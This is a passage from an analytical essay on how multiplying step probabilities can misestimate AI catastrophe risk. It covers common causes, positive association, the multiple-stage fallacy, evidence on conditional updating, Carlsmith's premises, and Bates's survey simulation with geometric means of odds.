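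Salo and colleagues show how much such knowledge can matter, using an example based on a nuclear waste repository in Dessel, Belgium. Nine uncertain factors, such as earthquakes, water flow and cracks in the concrete, affect the chance that people will receive more radiation than a safety threshold allows. Given only ranges for the marginal probabilities, that chance could be as high as 57.6 percent. Adding information about pairs of factors that directly influence each other lowers the maximum only to 57.1 percent. Also requiring every pair among six of the factors to be almost independent lowers it to 42.7 percent. Independence is therefore a strong claim about the world, since it accounts for nearly all of the reduction in this example. The figures illustrate the method and are not an assessment of the site.

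### A common cause

A common cause can make the independent product much too low even if no step affects any other. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. A catastrophe requires four steps, each with a probability of 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. In either case, the steps are independent of each other.

Each step has a marginal probability of 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying four of these gives 0.0625, a risk of 6.25 percent. But the forecaster is in either the hard world, where the risk is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, or the easy world, where it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The average of these two risks is 20.6 percent, more than three times the independent product.

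The independent product averages each step's probability over the two worlds and then multiplies the averages, when it should multiply within each world and then average the results. It therefore includes futures that occur in neither world, where alignment is hard at one step and easy at the next.

The chain rule avoids this error because each step that happens is evidence about which world the forecaster is in:

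| Step | Chance that alignment is hard, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | True chance of getting this far | Independent product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.68 | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.76 | 26% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.79 | 20.6% | 6.25% |

For example, the first step happens in 80 percent of hard worlds and 20 percent of easy ones, so if it happens, the chance that alignment is hard is 80 percent. The probability of the second step is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The conditional probabilities keep rising but never pass 0.8, because each step has a 20 percent chance of failing even if alignment is certain to be hard. Before rounding, their product is 20.56 percent, which equals the average of the risks in the two worlds.

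The error grows quickly with the number of steps. The true probability is 1.4 times the independent product with two steps, 3.3 times with four and 55 times with ten. The error also depends on how strongly the common cause affects each step. If each step has a probability of 0.6 in the hard world and 0.4 in the easy one, the true probability is only 1.2 times the independent product with four steps and about three times with ten. Ignoring the common cause therefore produces little error when the chain is short and the common cause is weak.

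A common cause can also make the product too high, if it makes some steps more likely and others less likely. Suppose the two equally likely worlds differ in how fast AI progresses. Fast progress makes it more likely that dangerous systems arrive by the deadline and that companies want to use them, so the first two steps each have a probability of 0.8. But it also alarms governments, so the last two steps, in which oversight fails and nobody stops the systems in time, each have a probability of 0.2. With slow progress, the first two steps each have a probability of 0.2 and the last two 0.8. Every step still has a marginal probability of 0.5, so the independent product is still 6.25 percent. The true probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 in either world, or 2.6 percent, which is less than half the independent product.

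### The same numbers in a model of survival

The independence assumption can also exaggerate the danger when all the events are positively related. Suppose humanity survives only if four things happen: developers solve alignment, companies avoid deploying unsafe systems, governments enforce the rules, and nobody steals the most dangerous models. Suppose also that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that each of the four has a probability of 0.8 in a competent world and 0.2 in an incompetent one.

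The arithmetic is the same as before, but the product is now the probability of survival. Under independence it is 6.25 percent, which implies a 93.75 percent risk of catastrophe. The true probability of survival is 20.6 percent, so the risk is 79.4 percent. A forecaster who ignores the common cause is too pessimistic, because if one of these things goes right, the others are more likely to go right too.

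This matters for arguments that list many separate conditions for ruin, as Soares did in 2022. Someone could turn such a list into an estimate by multiplying separate chances of solving each problem. With ten problems and the same two worlds, that would give a 0.1 percent chance of survival instead of the correct 5.4 percent. The risk is very high either way, but the difference between one chance in 1,000 and one in 19 may matter to someone deciding whether a safety effort is hopeless.

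Positive dependence has opposite effects in the two models because it makes it more likely both that all four events happen and that none do. Each of these probabilities rises from 6.25 to 20.6 percent, while mixed outcomes become less likely. The direction of the error therefore depends on how many of the events a catastrophe requires. If any three of the four harmful steps in the alignment example were enough, assuming independence would understate the risk, giving 31 percent instead of 42. If any two were enough, it would overstate the risk, giving 69 percent instead of 58.

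### Longer chains

For three or more steps, knowing how each pair is related is not enough to determine whether the independent product is too high or too low. Suppose any two of three dangerous developments, A, B and C, together provoke a worldwide shutdown that prevents the third. Of 100 equally likely futures, 20 contain only A and B, 20 only A and C, 20 only B and C, and 40 contain none of them.

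Each of the three developments happens in 40 of 100 futures, but all three never happen together. The true probability of all three is therefore 0, and the independent product, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 or 6.4 percent, is too high. Someone who looked only at pairs would expect the product to be too low, because every pair is positively dependent. Each pair occurs together in 20 futures, compared with 16 if the developments were independent.

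The reverse is possible too. If all three developments happen together in 10 of 100 futures and each happens alone in 30 others, every development still has a probability of 40 percent. Each pair now occurs together in only 10 futures, instead of the 16 expected under independence, so every pair is negatively dependent. Yet the true probability of all three is 10 percent, above the independent product of 6.4 percent. A cross-impact table that contains only the effects of single events on one another can therefore give the wrong answer about whether the independent product is too high or too low.

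A forecaster can tell whether the independent product is too low, too high or exact by comparing the conditional and marginal probability of every step. Dividing the conditional probability by the marginal one gives a ratio for each step, and multiplying these ratios gives the true joint probability divided by the independent product. In the shutdown example, the ratio is 1 for A, 1.25 for B given A, and 0 for C given both, so the result is 0. If no ratio is below 1, the independent product cannot be too high. If some are above 1 and others below it, the direction of the error depends on their sizes. Suppose three steps have marginal probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and the correct conditional probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25. The second probability doubles and the third halves, and these changes happen to cancel, so both products are 6 percent and the independent product is exact.

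This test requires conditional probabilities, which a forecaster who multiplies marginal probabilities doesn't have. A condition called association lets the forecaster tell whether the product is too low or too high without knowing the conditional probabilities. Esary, Proschan and Walkup introduced association in a 1966 report for Boeing's research laboratories, *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, and developed its general properties in a 1967 journal paper, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*.

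To apply the definition to a chain, we score each step 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. We then consider quantities that never fall when another step happens, such as the number of steps that happen, or a score of 1 if both A and B happen and 0 otherwise. The steps are positively associated if no two such quantities have a negative covariance. The steps in the shutdown example are not positively associated, because "both A and B" has a negative covariance with C. A and B both happen in 20 percent of futures and C in 40 percent, but the three never happen together, so the covariance is 0 − 0.2 × 0.4, or −0.08.

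Esary and colleagues prove that if the steps are positively associated, the probability that all of them happen is at least the independent product. The definition of positive association covers both whether the first step happens and whether all the others happen, so the covariance between the two isn't negative. The probability of the whole chain is therefore at least the probability of the first step times the probability that all the others happen. Repeating the argument splits off the second step, then the third, until only the product of the marginal probabilities is left. The probability that none of the steps happens is likewise at least the product of their separate probabilities of not happening.

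Forecasters can establish association without checking every possible pair of quantities. Independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that never fall when those variables rise. The steps are therefore positively associated if a few independent background causes and some unrelated luck determine whether each step happens, and a rise in any of these never makes a step less likely. The original example with hard and easy alignment meets this condition, but the example with fast and slow progress doesn't, because faster progress makes the last two steps less likely.

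*False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) proves the same inequality from a condition closer to how people reason about evidence. For a chain of steps, the condition is that when we learn the outcomes of any group of steps, finding that more of them happened never lowers the probability of any outcome that further steps can only help bring about. The shutdown example fails this condition too, because C is certain if A has happened and B has not, but impossible if both have happened.

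An engineer may be happy with an estimate of reliability that is too low. Esary and colleagues wanted to know when a product of simpler reliabilities is a safe lower limit on the reliability of a whole machine. If the machine's parts are positively associated, its reliability is at least as high as the product, so any error is on the side of caution. In a chain of steps that leads to catastrophe, the same inequality means that the probability of catastrophe is at least as high as the product, so any error underestimates the danger.

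The steps to an AI catastrophe may or may not be positively associated. Difficult alignment probably makes several of Carlsmith's premises more likely together. If that were the only important connection, multiplying marginal probabilities would underestimate the risk. Carlsmith's six numbers, if misread as marginal, would then imply a risk between 5.1 and 40 percent instead of between 0 and 40. But very hard alignment might also produce early, visible failures that lead governments to act, and a trillion-dollar disaster, Carlsmith's fourth premise, could make people much more determined to prevent the fifth. When capabilities, economic pressure, regulation and safety research all affect one another, some influences raise the risk and others lower it, and only a calculation that includes their sizes can show which effect is greater.

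Negative association also makes the independent product too high for a long chain. Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, study events that tend to make one another less likely. A standard example is drawing names from a hat without replacement, where each name drawn leaves fewer places for the rest. Under negative association, any quantity that rises with one group of steps has a zero or negative covariance with any quantity that rises with a separate group. The groups must be separate because no step can be negatively related to itself. Steps that compete for a fixed budget or a limited supply of chips could behave this way.

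The table gives the direction of the error for the main types of model. For two events, "positive" and "negative" refer to the sign of their covariance. For more than two, they mean positive and negative association, so knowing the sign of the covariance for each pair is not enough.

| Catastrophe happens if | Dependence among the listed events | Estimated risk if the forecaster assumes independence |
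|---|---|---|
| every harmful step happens | positive | too low |
| every harmful step happens | negative | too high |
| any one of several routes succeeds | positive | too high |
| any one of several routes succeeds | negative | too low |
| every safeguard fails | positive, for example because of a shared flaw | too low |
| every safeguard fails | negative | too high |
| any one condition for survival is missing | positive | too high |
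| any one condition for survival is missing | negative | too low |
| some number of steps between one and all happen | positive or negative | too low or too high, depending on the number needed and the probabilities |
| any of the above | a mixture of positive and negative | too low, too high or right by luck |
| any of the above | none | exact |

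## Whether people give properly conditional numbers

The chain rule gives the right answer only if a forecaster puts properly conditional probabilities into it. Yudkowsky doubts that people can do this reliably. His name for the resulting error is the "multiple-stage fallacy": someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a misleadingly small number. This is the objection that Soares raised against Carlsmith's estimate. It combines several claims, which need different evidence:

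- People don't update enough on the earlier steps. Some use marginal probabilities, and even those who try to suppose that the earlier steps have happened don't change their minds as much as they would if they saw them happen.
- People avoid probabilities near 100 percent, so every added step lowers the product, however safe that step is.
- People list steps as required when the outcome could happen without them.

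Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages, and recommends never using the method.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

The standard example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015, he gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and six halves multiply to 1.6 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75 percent, whereas Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25 percent.

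Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already survived four stages. The example also shows the reluctance to use high numbers. To match the market, a forecaster would have needed about 90 percent for the delegates and 80 percent for the convention, which would have sounded overconfident beforehand.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Traders in March knew how Trump had passed the four stages, including his margins and which rivals had dropped out. A forecaster in August had to average over all the ways he might pass them, whether narrowly or easily, so the correct conditional probability may have been below 75 percent. Even if it was 75 percent, using it in Silver's chain raises the forecast to only 4.7 percent, because the first four stages still multiply to 6.25 percent. One surprising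 nomination cannot show that either figure was wrong.

Silver's estimate of Trump's chances rose to about 5 percent in September, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and to 12 or 13 percent by early January, according to Fortune (2016). No state had voted by then, so at least four stages remained, and a 50 percent chance of surviving each would have given Trump at most about a 6 percent chance overall. Seeing Trump survive the early stages seems to have raised Silver's estimate for the later ones more than imagining it had. But the original numbers may have been poor guesses. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with Silver's admission that the forecast had no real statistical model behind it, and argues that the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time.

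### Supposing an event and learning that it happened

The chain rule is an identity, so none of this counts against it. If the product gives the wrong probability that all the steps will happen, at least one of the inputs is wrong. Whether people update enough is therefore a psychological question about whether supposing that an event has happened changes their other beliefs as much as learning that it has.

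Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested this with 60 Princeton undergraduates, who estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 election. A group with no further information gave an average of 51 percent. A second group, asked to suppose that Clinton had had the same result in another state, averaged 53 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. A third group, which saw the other state's actual result on a website, averaged 64 percent. The students who learned a result were also more accurate. Those who only supposed one scored about as well as someone who answered 50 percent every time.

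An error of this size could make a chained estimate badly wrong. In the earlier example with hard and easy alignment, the true risk is 20.6 percent, but multiplying the steps as if they were independent gives 6.25 percent. A forecaster who made only two-thirteenths of each necessary adjustment would arrive at 7.8 percent, even while sincerely describing every number as conditional.

The error from supposing can go in either direction, though. In two other experiments, Zhao and colleagues showed students decks of cards with an animal and a color on each card, then asked, for example, how likely a card was to show a dog if it was green. Students who only supposed the color or animal were off by an average of 16 and 21 percentage points in the two experiments, compared with 9 and 13 for those who saw it. The answers from students who only supposed were further from 50 percent than the other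 group's in one experiment and closer in the other.

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found a clearer direction of error, with people underusing evidence more when they had to suppose it than when they saw it. In the online experiment, a computer picked one of two bags with known mixtures of blue and orange balls and drew a ball from it. Some participants saw the ball before estimating which bag it came from, while others had to suppose its color. Supposing the color raised the average distance from the correct answer by more than 50 percent. The effect was larger when the evidence was stronger, which is worrying for a chain whose early steps would be very surprising.

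Some participants considered both possible colors side by side. This removed the extra error when a blue ball favored one bag exactly as strongly as an orange ball favored the other, but didn't help when the evidence was lopsided. A forecaster could similarly estimate each step twice, once assuming the previous step happened and once assuming it didn't, but this may not help much because the evidence in an AI forecast is usually lopsided.

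### Why a long chain may be harder

The experiments involve a single piece of evidence about a simple question. Some critics of long chains argue that the problem is worse for AI, because a forecaster's estimates for different steps depend on the same few general beliefs. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will probably think both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned system could take over quickly. Someone who thinks society gives in to strong incentives will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them. If an early step that seemed unlikely happens, the forecaster should revise the general belief that led to the low estimate. But it is much easier to accept the surprising fact for the sake of argument and leave the general belief unchanged.

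These critics also point out that people usually estimate such chains because somebody else disagrees with them. Each step that comes true is then evidence for the other person's view, even if the forecaster can't see what is right about it. A trader who has lost money betting against the market on three unrelated companies should hesitate before a fourth bet, even without knowing what went wrong. A theorem about idealized reasoners supports the general idea. When a simple procedure produces a long series of statements, such a reasoner eventually comes to trust the next one if it supposes that all the earlier ones are true. But the theorem only covers the long run, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how much trust is due after three or four steps.

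The argument also assumes that the same rival was right about every step. Silver wrote the six stages himself, and many people who expect powerful AI think it will be safe. The superforecaster panel, for example, rated Carlsmith's first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith did, but rated disempowerment as much less likely. If those three premises came true, the panel would look like the better forecaster, and deferring to it would lower the estimate for the later steps.

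A careful forecaster can also correct for some of the dependence. Yudkowsky's example of an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" chain was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that every number was conditional, as a footnote said. For example, he gave a low probability to a simulation of the revived person being too expensive to run, because a world that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap, powerful computers.

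Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to fully absorb a series of imagined surprises, and a comment on Yudkowsky's post shows how much a forecaster can miss. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3 percent chance that a person would be safely frozen and stay frozen. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which the commenter thought would make nine of the ten remaining ways to fail less likely. With about 30 probabilities in the model, nobody could easily find every such explanation and adjust all the numbers to match.

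### Numbers near 100 percent

A step that is almost certain should barely affect the product. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 80 percent and a forecaster divides it into ten equally likely steps. Each step needs a conditional probability of 97.8 percent. A forecaster who is unwilling to go above 90 percent for any step will get at most 35 percent for the whole chain, and one who is unwilling to go above 80 percent will get at most 11 percent.

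Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, report an experiment that supports this part of the charge. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, people in one group named a value that they thought had only a 10 percent chance of being too high, or only a 10 percent chance of being too low. A second group saw the median answers and gave the odds that each one was above the true value. If the groups had agreed, the second group's odds would have been 9 to 1, or 90 percent, but their median was 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Multiplying six steps gives 53 percent if each step is put at 90 percent, but only 18 percent if each is put at 75 percent.

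The first group was overconfident about these quantities. The second was right to be less confident, but it overcorrected. General advice can't easily fix this bias, because telling people to be less confident would improve their estimates on the first task and worsen them on the second. In a chain, moderate probabilities for the steps can also combine into an extremely confident claim that the outcome won't happen.

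A bias toward the middle can also raise an estimate. If someone thinks a step has a 1 percent chance but gives 10 percent because going lower feels uncomfortable, the product will be ten times too high. The bias lowers the product only when the correct conditional probabilities are mostly high, which is more likely when the chain has many steps that nearly always follow from the previous ones.

### Steps that are optional

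Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives the probability that all six are true, but a catastrophe could happen even if some are false. To correct for this, a forecaster can divide the product by the share of catastrophes in which all six are true. Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1 percent would rise to 6.4 percent if that share were 80 percent, and to 10.2 percent if it were 50 percent.

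Carlsmith doubts that the other half could be so large, because almost any takeover by 2070 would require advanced systems to be feasible, seek power, do enormous damage and disempower people. The premises most likely to be false in a catastrophe are those about strong incentives and the difficulty of making systems safe, since somebody might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident.

Because they compound, errors in the conditional probabilities can distort an estimate more than leaving out alternative routes does. If six steps should each have a conditional probability of 70 percent and a forecaster gives each one 50 percent, the product is 1.6 percent instead of 11.8 percent. Correcting for alternative routes would change the estimate that much only if the listed steps all occurred in fewer than one in seven catastrophes. That could be true of one very specific story, but it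 is unlikely for steps as broad as Carlsmith's. Yudkowsky doesn't think optional steps played a critical role in Silver's forecast either.

### Judging the outcome as a whole

The faults of multiplication don't show that a direct judgement would be better, since a direct judgement can hide how many things the outcome requires, as Carlsmith points out. Carlsmith made a three-premise version of the argument partly to check for bias, and it gave about the same result as the original six premises. Carlsmith also restated both versions in terms of how humanity would avoid catastrophe. These checks are useful for finding inconsistency, but they are weak tests for bias because Carlsmith already had the six original numbers in mind.

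There is good evidence that people overestimate the probability that several events will all happen when they judge it as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48 percent chance of winning and the single draw had a 50 percent chance. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, although that bet had a 52 percent chance of winning.

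*On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports the same pattern in choices between gambles. People's estimates of the probability of a compound event stay too close to the probabilities of its parts. They therefore overestimate how likely an event is when every part must happen, and underestimate it when only one must. Tversky and Kahneman think this makes people too optimistic about plans, which usually require many things to go right, and too little worried about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, where one fault may be enough to cause a failure. A direct estimate of AI risk could therefore be too high if catastrophe requires a long chain of events, and too low if it can happen in many ways.

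Writing down the probabilities of separate events helps people estimate the chance that they all happen. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 41 students learn from repeated samples how many marbles in each of four boxes were colored. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular combination from two boxes. Those who had to remember their estimates for the separate boxes overestimated the combinations by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with eight points for those who could see their estimates on the screen.

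Many students in both groups seem to have averaged the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. For two events with probabilities of 50 and 80 percent, a typical average of this kind is 56 percent, while the correct answer is 40 percent. More practice with the boxes didn't fix this in an earlier experiment. A forecaster with a calculator would avoid this error. But the draws were independent, so the experiment didn't test whether people can estimate the conditional probabilities that a chain about AI needs.

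Breaking an event into parts can also change how likely the parts seem. According to support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability, an event seems more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. In Kaufman's example, someone puts the chance of a war at 50 percent, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50 percent each. All three figures can be right only if neither war ever happens without the other. Kaufman's first model of cryonics had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone had a 75 percent chance of preventing success. A later version removed most of them.

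The direction of this bias depends on what the forecaster lists. Listing ways for humanity to escape, as Bentham's Bulldog did, may make survival seem more likely, while listing ways catastrophe could happen may make it seem less likely. Fox's *Partition-Edit-Count* found that even the way a problem groups the same possibilities can affect conditional judgements. It is therefore worth estimating the same outcome from several lists written by people who disagree about it.

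Kaufman argues that decomposition works well in practice, and cites the way businesses predict how many potential customers will buy something, by estimating the share who pass each stage and multiplying. But a business can often get properly conditional probabilities from data, by measuring how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe.

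Evidence from forecasting is closer to the AI case. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used decomposition "all the time". This suggests that good forecasters find decomposition useful, but it is a recollection, not a comparison of forecasts made with and without it. These forecasters also tend to use short chains about near-term events and get regular feedback on whether they were right.

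### A test on Carlsmith's fifth premise

Carlsmith gives a 40 percent chance that power-seeking AI will disempower nearly all of humanity, if the first four premises are true. That number is properly conditional only if it accounts for what someone would learn from the four premises coming true.

They would learn that developers had failed to make some advanced systems safe, that people had deployed those systems anyway, and that, despite any earlier warnings, nobody had stopped the systems before they did a trillion dollars of damage. This suggests that alignment is hard and that companies and governments respond badly to danger, which makes disempowerment more likely.

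They would also learn some reassuring things. The systems would have revealed themselves while humanity could still respond, whereas a more capable system might have waited until it could win. The damage could lead to recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban. The fourth premise is also about the total damage from all such systems, so decades of smaller incidents could make it true even if none came close to a takeover.

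The size of the adjustment depends on how strongly these facts are connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to respond well or badly to dangerous AI. Power-seeking systems do a trillion dollars of damage in 40 percent of the worlds that respond well and 90 percent of those that respond badly, which averages to Carlsmith's 65 percent for the fourth premise. After such damage, disempowerment follows in 20 percent of the worlds that respond well and 60 percent of those that respond badly. A forecaster who forgot to update would average these and get 40 percent. But the damage is evidence of a bad response, and raises the probability of one from 50 to 69 percent. The correct figure for the fifth premise is therefore 48 percent, which would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 6.1 percent.

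The adjustment is much larger for someone who doesn't know which expert to believe. With equal weight on each of the six reviewers in the earlier table, the average answer for the fifth premise is 52 percent. But Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave the highest answers for that premise, also gave the first four premises much higher joint probabilities than the others did. If those four premises came true, these two reviewers would together deserve about three-quarters of the weight, and the weighted average for the fifth would rise to 79 percent. Someone who averaged the answers to each question separately would miss this, even though every reviewer had given a conditional probability.

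Carlsmith may already have made the necessary adjustment, because the explanation for the 40 percent takes into account how dire things would look after so much damage. Even if Carlsmith didn't adjust enough, raising this premise to 100 percent would only bring the total to 12.8 percent. To get from Carlsmith's estimate to Soares's 77 percent, a critic would have to show that several other numbers are also much too low.

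## Uncertain inputs sampled as if unrelated

A forecaster who doesn't know which expert to believe can try to use all their answers. For his 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, surveyed people who follow the debate about AI risk and combined their answers in a simulation. He arrived at a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, although nearly everyone in the survey thought the risk was higher. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its 2023 contest, but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

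The result is so low because Bates combined answers from different people into single forecasts, then averaged those forecasts in a way that gives very low ones a lot of influence. The averaging accounts for most of the reduction.

### From 42 people to 5,000 forecasts

Bates adapted Carlsmith's six steps. His version assumes that somebody has invented AGI, sets no deadline, and adds a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately tell an AI to cause. Each question assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

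| Step | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
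| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then used a computer to build "synthetic" forecasts. For each of the six questions, the computer picked a respondent at random and took that person's answer, so the answers usually came from different people. It multiplied the six answers to get one synthetic forecast, which might not match the views of anyone in the survey. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent were at 50 percent or higher.

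Bates summarized the 5,000 forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, he converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied the n odds together, took the nth root and converted the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 10 and 50 percent, the odds are 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/9, its square root is 1/3, and odds of 1/3 are a probability of 25 percent. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 30 percent. Bates prefers the geometric mean because the arithmetic mean barely changes when a forecast rises from 99 to 99.99 percent, although the odds increase by a factor of about 100.

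### The Fermi paradox

The sampling method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that we see no sign of alien civilizations even though the galaxy has an enormous number of stars. Researchers often estimate how many civilizations there should be by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of habitable planets where life begins.

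Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how a single best guess for each factor can mislead. The chance that a civilization arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average and practically no chance of being empty. But when a computer draws the nine factors at random, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws can make civilizations extremely unlikely at every star.

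Both calculations give an average of 100 civilizations, and uncertainty changes only the chance that there are none. Scott Alexander, in *SSC Journal Club* (2018), imagines that God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilizations if it came up heads and none if it came up tails. The average is 5 billion, but finding none would be unsurprising because it has a 50% chance.

This reasoning doesn't apply to Bates's 1.6 percent. The Fermi calculation produces a number of civilizations, and the average can be a poor guide to the chance that there are none, whereas Bates's calculation directly produces the probability of the event he cares about. If a fair coin flip decided between certain catastrophe and perfect safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 50 percent, the arithmetic mean of 100 and 0.

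Sandberg and colleagues effectively use an arithmetic mean too. When they mixed published estimates of the factors, 30 percent of their synthetic estimates implied an average of less than one civilization in the galaxy. They use that share as the probability that we are alone because it nearly equals the average chance of an empty galaxy across all the estimates. Bates borrowed their sampling method but averaged differently.

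### What each choice does

Suppose two inputs are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If a computer samples them separately, their product has a 25% chance of being 0.01, a 50% chance of being 0.09 and a 25% chance of being 0.81. If the inputs always have the same value, the product is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.81.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs sampled separately | 25% | 12.5% |
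| Inputs always move together | 41% | 17% |

The 16-point gap between the arithmetic means is the covariance of the two inputs. Sampling each input independently removes this covariance, so the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however uncertain the inputs are.

The arithmetic means of the six answers multiply to 9.7 percent, which is also the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts. A reader of Bates's essay had predicted that the survey would show this.

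Bates attributes the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent to uncertainty that other forecasters had ignored. But the 18.7 percent comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and then multiplying the means, while the 1.6 percent comes from multiplying first and then averaging the products. Most answers about single steps are high, and answers of 99 percent or more pull those averages up, whereas most of the products are low, so taking the same kind of mean lowers the result. With arithmetic means throughout, the estimate would have been 9.7 percent both before and after the simulation.

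### Keeping each person's answers together

Another reader suggested a test of the mixing. If people's answers to different questions are unrelated, the synthetic forecasts should look like the forecasts you get by multiplying each person's own six answers. Bates ran the comparison:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic forecasts | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

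Mixing people's answers cuts the arithmetic mean by almost half and the geometric mean by about a third. Missing answers may explain a little of this reduction. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean reduces the estimate much more, by a factor of six for the synthetic forecasts and more than seven for the real ones.

Bates concluded that mixing might be lowering the result by about 50 percent, which he didn't consider decisive when people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more. He also measured the correlations between the answers and found more than chance would produce. Most involved the question about how hard alignment is, and more were positive than negative. He accepted this as some evidence of a general tendency toward optimism or pessimism, but thought the correlations were too weak to overturn his conclusions.

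Weak correlations can still add up, because six steps form 15 pairs. The 19 answers below 10 percent also came from just ten people, three of whom gave three or more. If those answers had been scattered at random over the whole survey, we would expect fewer than one person to give three or more.

A critic illustrated the problem with two imaginary experts, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of six steps 10 percent, for a total risk of one in a million, and Bjorn gives each 99 percent, for a total of 94 percent. Someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at 47 percent. Picking one of their answers at random for each step gives an arithmetic mean of only 2.6 percent, because it assumes that Aida is probably right about some steps and Bjorn about others. Disagreement this consistent probably comes from different general beliefs, so if a step Aida thought unlikely happens, we should doubt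 her other answers too. Picking separately for each step would make sense if they disagreed about six unrelated facts.

Even without any mixing, the geometric mean of odds for Aida's and Bjorn's totals is 0.4 percent. Bates replied that the geometric mean is the better summary, since the arithmetic mean treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1 percent. But someone who gives Bjorn a 50 percent chance of being right can't also think that catastrophe is very unlikely, even though the arithmetic mean doesn't show how confident Aida is.

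### Which average to bet on

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3 percent or 33 percent. As one of Bates's critics pointed out, the overall risk is then 18 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 11 percent. An insurer who charged 11 cents for each dollar of cover would lose an average of 7 cents per dollar covered.

Bates's own results show the same problem. In 7.6 percent of his synthetic forecasts, the risk is above 35 percent. If the forecasts represent equally likely states of the world, as his interpretation requires, those forecasts alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, to the total risk. The probability of catastrophe therefore cannot be 1.6 percent.

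The argument for the geometric mean is better when the aim is to combine several forecasters' opinions. Readers on both sides of the debate cited two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. A forecaster with good reasons for an extreme view may also deserve the extra influence it gives them. But this evidence is about forecasts that people actually made, and it doesn't clearly favor a low number here. The 23.2 percent in the survey table is the geometric mean of odds for respondents' direct answers about the overall risk. For the same respondents' multiplied answers, that mean is 2.3 percent.

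That tenfold gap may come partly from catastrophes that don't fit the six steps, and partly from the difficulty of giving properly conditional answers or from direct judgements that are too high. The choice of average can't show which set of answers is better.

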